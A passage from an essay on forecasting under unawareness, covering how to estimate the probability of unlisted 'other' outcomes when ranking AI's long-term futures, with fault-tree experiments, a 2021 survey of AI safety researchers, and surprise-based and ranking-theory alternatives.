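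Past lists can provide a rough estimate of c, the catch-all's probability. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which this probability depends on how often a person's awareness has proved too limited before. Suppose an institute has published 40 lists of possible outcomes, and in two cases what happened wasn't on the list. That suggests a c of about 5%. But if the 40 cases were independent and alike, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 17%, so we couldn't tell from this record whether c was below the ministry's 11%. Lists of AI's long-term futures have no such record yet, because those futures haven't arrived.

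The record also matters when the forecaster discovers a future she had missed. Overlooking something quite likely, such as the treaty, is evidence that her lists are worse than she thought. She might reasonably make the catch-all larger than it was at the start and scale down the other futures to make room. Moving 6% from the catch-all to the treaty would instead leave 4%, as if there were now less left to discover.

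A rough number is often good enough for a decision. The ministry needs to know only whether c is above or below 11%, so it can use an estimate from a forecaster who would be amazed if c were above 5%, or from one who would be amazed if c were below 20%. But neither estimate helps the ministry work out L, the loss in a future the forecaster can't describe.

### What people leave for the last row

People who do give the catch-all a number tend to make it too small. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned an average of 8% of failures to that last branch.

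Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only 22% under "all other problems" when their colleagues' answers to the full tree implied 44%.

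This resembles partition dependence, and it is a reason to doubt a stated c. The second group's figure was less than a third of what it should have been. If the ministry's forecaster said 5% and made an error of the same size, her c should be about 17%, and the ranking would no longer settle the decision. Nobody knows whether the error would be that large for AI. The causes missing from the car example were also familiar, so the experiment measured how easily people overlook what they know. It can't show how well they allow for things nobody has thought of.

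A 2021 survey found a different pattern among specialists. Of the 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who received it, 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% among five published scenarios and "other scenarios". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were 15–18% and 25%, respectively.

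These researchers gave the catch-all 25%, while an equal split among six entries would have given it about 17%, so they didn't neglect it. Some of them described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up, so part of the 25% was for futures that somebody had thought of but not published. It is impossible to say whether 25% was enough, because there is no full tree to compare it with.

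If the survey had published only a ranking by median, "other scenarios" would have come first, and the order of the five below it would have meant almost nothing because their medians were so close. Opinions also differed widely, with each of the five getting 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey defined a catastrophe broadly enough to include both overuse and underuse of AI, which may have made "other scenarios" look larger. The results are five years old but still useful as an example of specialists openly acknowledging that their field's list was incomplete.

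Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick recommended an "other" category for risk assessments in 1981. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reply that admitting that a list has gaps doesn't prevent anyone from being surprised by what is missing. They think assessors should move as many possibilities as they can out of "other" and on to the list. The fault-tree results support this, since people took the missing causes far more seriously when they could see them. But some possibilities will always be missing, so even a list of 30 futures still needs an "other" category.

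### Surprise instead of probability

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a measure that wouldn't have to be divided among the possibilities. He proposed asking how surprised one would be if an outcome occurred, from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment. Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that any probability given to a new future must be taken from the others or from the catch-all, whereas degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. A forecaster who wouldn't be at all surprised by fast or moderate growth can hear about a possible treaty, decide that it wouldn't surprise her either, and leave her other judgements unchanged.

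Shackle thought that people choose between plans by looking at one good and one bad outcome of each, the two that draw the most attention because of what is at stake and how possible they seem. For the ministry, these might be the $4 million advantage if growth is fast and a costly mistake in a future that would be only mildly surprising. This may be a fair description of how officials think, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake with a 5% chance from one with a 40% chance if neither would surprise them.

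In the 1980s, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built a more exact system, ranking theory, which uses whole numbers for degrees of disbelief. A rank of 0 means no disbelief, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one outcome must have rank 0, and several can share a rank. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of A's rank and B's rank. When a person learns that something is true, they discard the outcomes it excludes and subtract the same number from all the remaining ranks, so that the lowest is 0 again.

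Suppose a forecaster gives fast and moderate growth rank 0, slow growth rank 1 and explosive growth rank 3. If new data exclude the first two, she subtracts 1 from the other ranks, which leaves slow growth at 0 and explosive growth at 2. She can add a treaty at rank 2 without changing these ranks. But to say she believes one of the listed futures will occur, she has to give the catch-all a rank above 0, so she still needs a view about the futures she can't describe.

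Both systems are also poor at adding up small chances. Suppose there are 40 mutually exclusive futures that nobody has listed, each with a probability of 1%. Each would be surprising, and in Spohn's system "one of these 40" is exactly as surprising as the least surprising of them, even though its probability is 40%. A long-range forecaster of AI should worry about this situation, because she can find every strange future far-fetched and still have good reason to expect that something strange will happen.

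Asking about surprise may be more useful for making people think harder. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this online with 264 native English speakers who had university degrees. Participants saw diagrams of what might drive Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths that month and a median price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value of each for a later date. One group was asked for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "probable" values. The table compares the widths of the ranges in standard deviations.

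| Comparison | Covid deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| "surprising" wider than "plausible" by | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| "surprising" wider than "probable" by | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "plausible" wider than "probable" by | 0.19 | 0.27 |

"Surprising" produced the widest ranges in both subjects. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" much alike, which is a problem for scenario planners who use "plausible" to broaden their clients' thinking. Their conclusion is roughly right, but the house-price ranges were slightly wider for "plausible", and the difference was statistically significant on the researchers' one-sided test. That difference, and the one between "surprising" and "plausible" for Covid deaths, would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-sided test. The clearest evidence for the effect of "surprising" therefore comes from house prices.

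People naturally give more extreme values when asked for surprising ones, and the researchers didn't check whether the wider ranges more often included what happened later. Participants were also extending the range of a quantity they had been given. A forecaster who says that METR's horizon could grow a hundredfold in 2027 has widened her range, but she hasn't thought of the treaty. It would be worth giving AI specialists a list of futures, asking half of them for "plausible" additions and half for "surprising" ones, and counting the new futures each group produced.

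### How complete is the evidence?

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it, a distinction that doesn't require a full list of outcomes. Weight is close to what intelligence agencies now rate as confidence. New evidence can make a claim less probable and still add weight. Keynes also described weight as a balance between what one knows and what one doesn't. On that reading, evidence can reduce weight if it reveals more ignorance than it removes, as when a forecaster discovers that she has overlooked a treaty.

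In their paper on Keynes, Derbyshire and colleagues turn this into a method for scenario planners, who often have to choose the two most uncertain factors to build their scenarios around. They suggest ranking the factors by how complete the evidence is. Their example is a mining company that supplies makers of electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years. By then, sales of electric cars might be anywhere from 20 million to 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate anywhere from −2% to 15%. For each factor, the planners would judge how much of the relevant evidence is conclusive, how much is available but incomplete, and how much room is left for causes nobody has yet imagined.

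People can sometimes judge how much room there is for unimagined outcomes by comparing cases. There is more room for them in 20 years than in one, and in a new venture than in an established business. Derbyshire and colleagues admit that the ranking may still be ambiguous, because one factor could have both more conclusive evidence and more room for complete surprises than another.

A forecaster who ranks AI's possible futures could also say how much evidence she has about each one. Suppose she puts slow growth third and explosive growth fourth. She has years of data on how growth slows when money or computing power runs short, but very little on what happens when AI systems do most of the research. If she tells her readers this, they will know that a single good study could move explosive growth up the list, while slow growth will probably stay about where it is.
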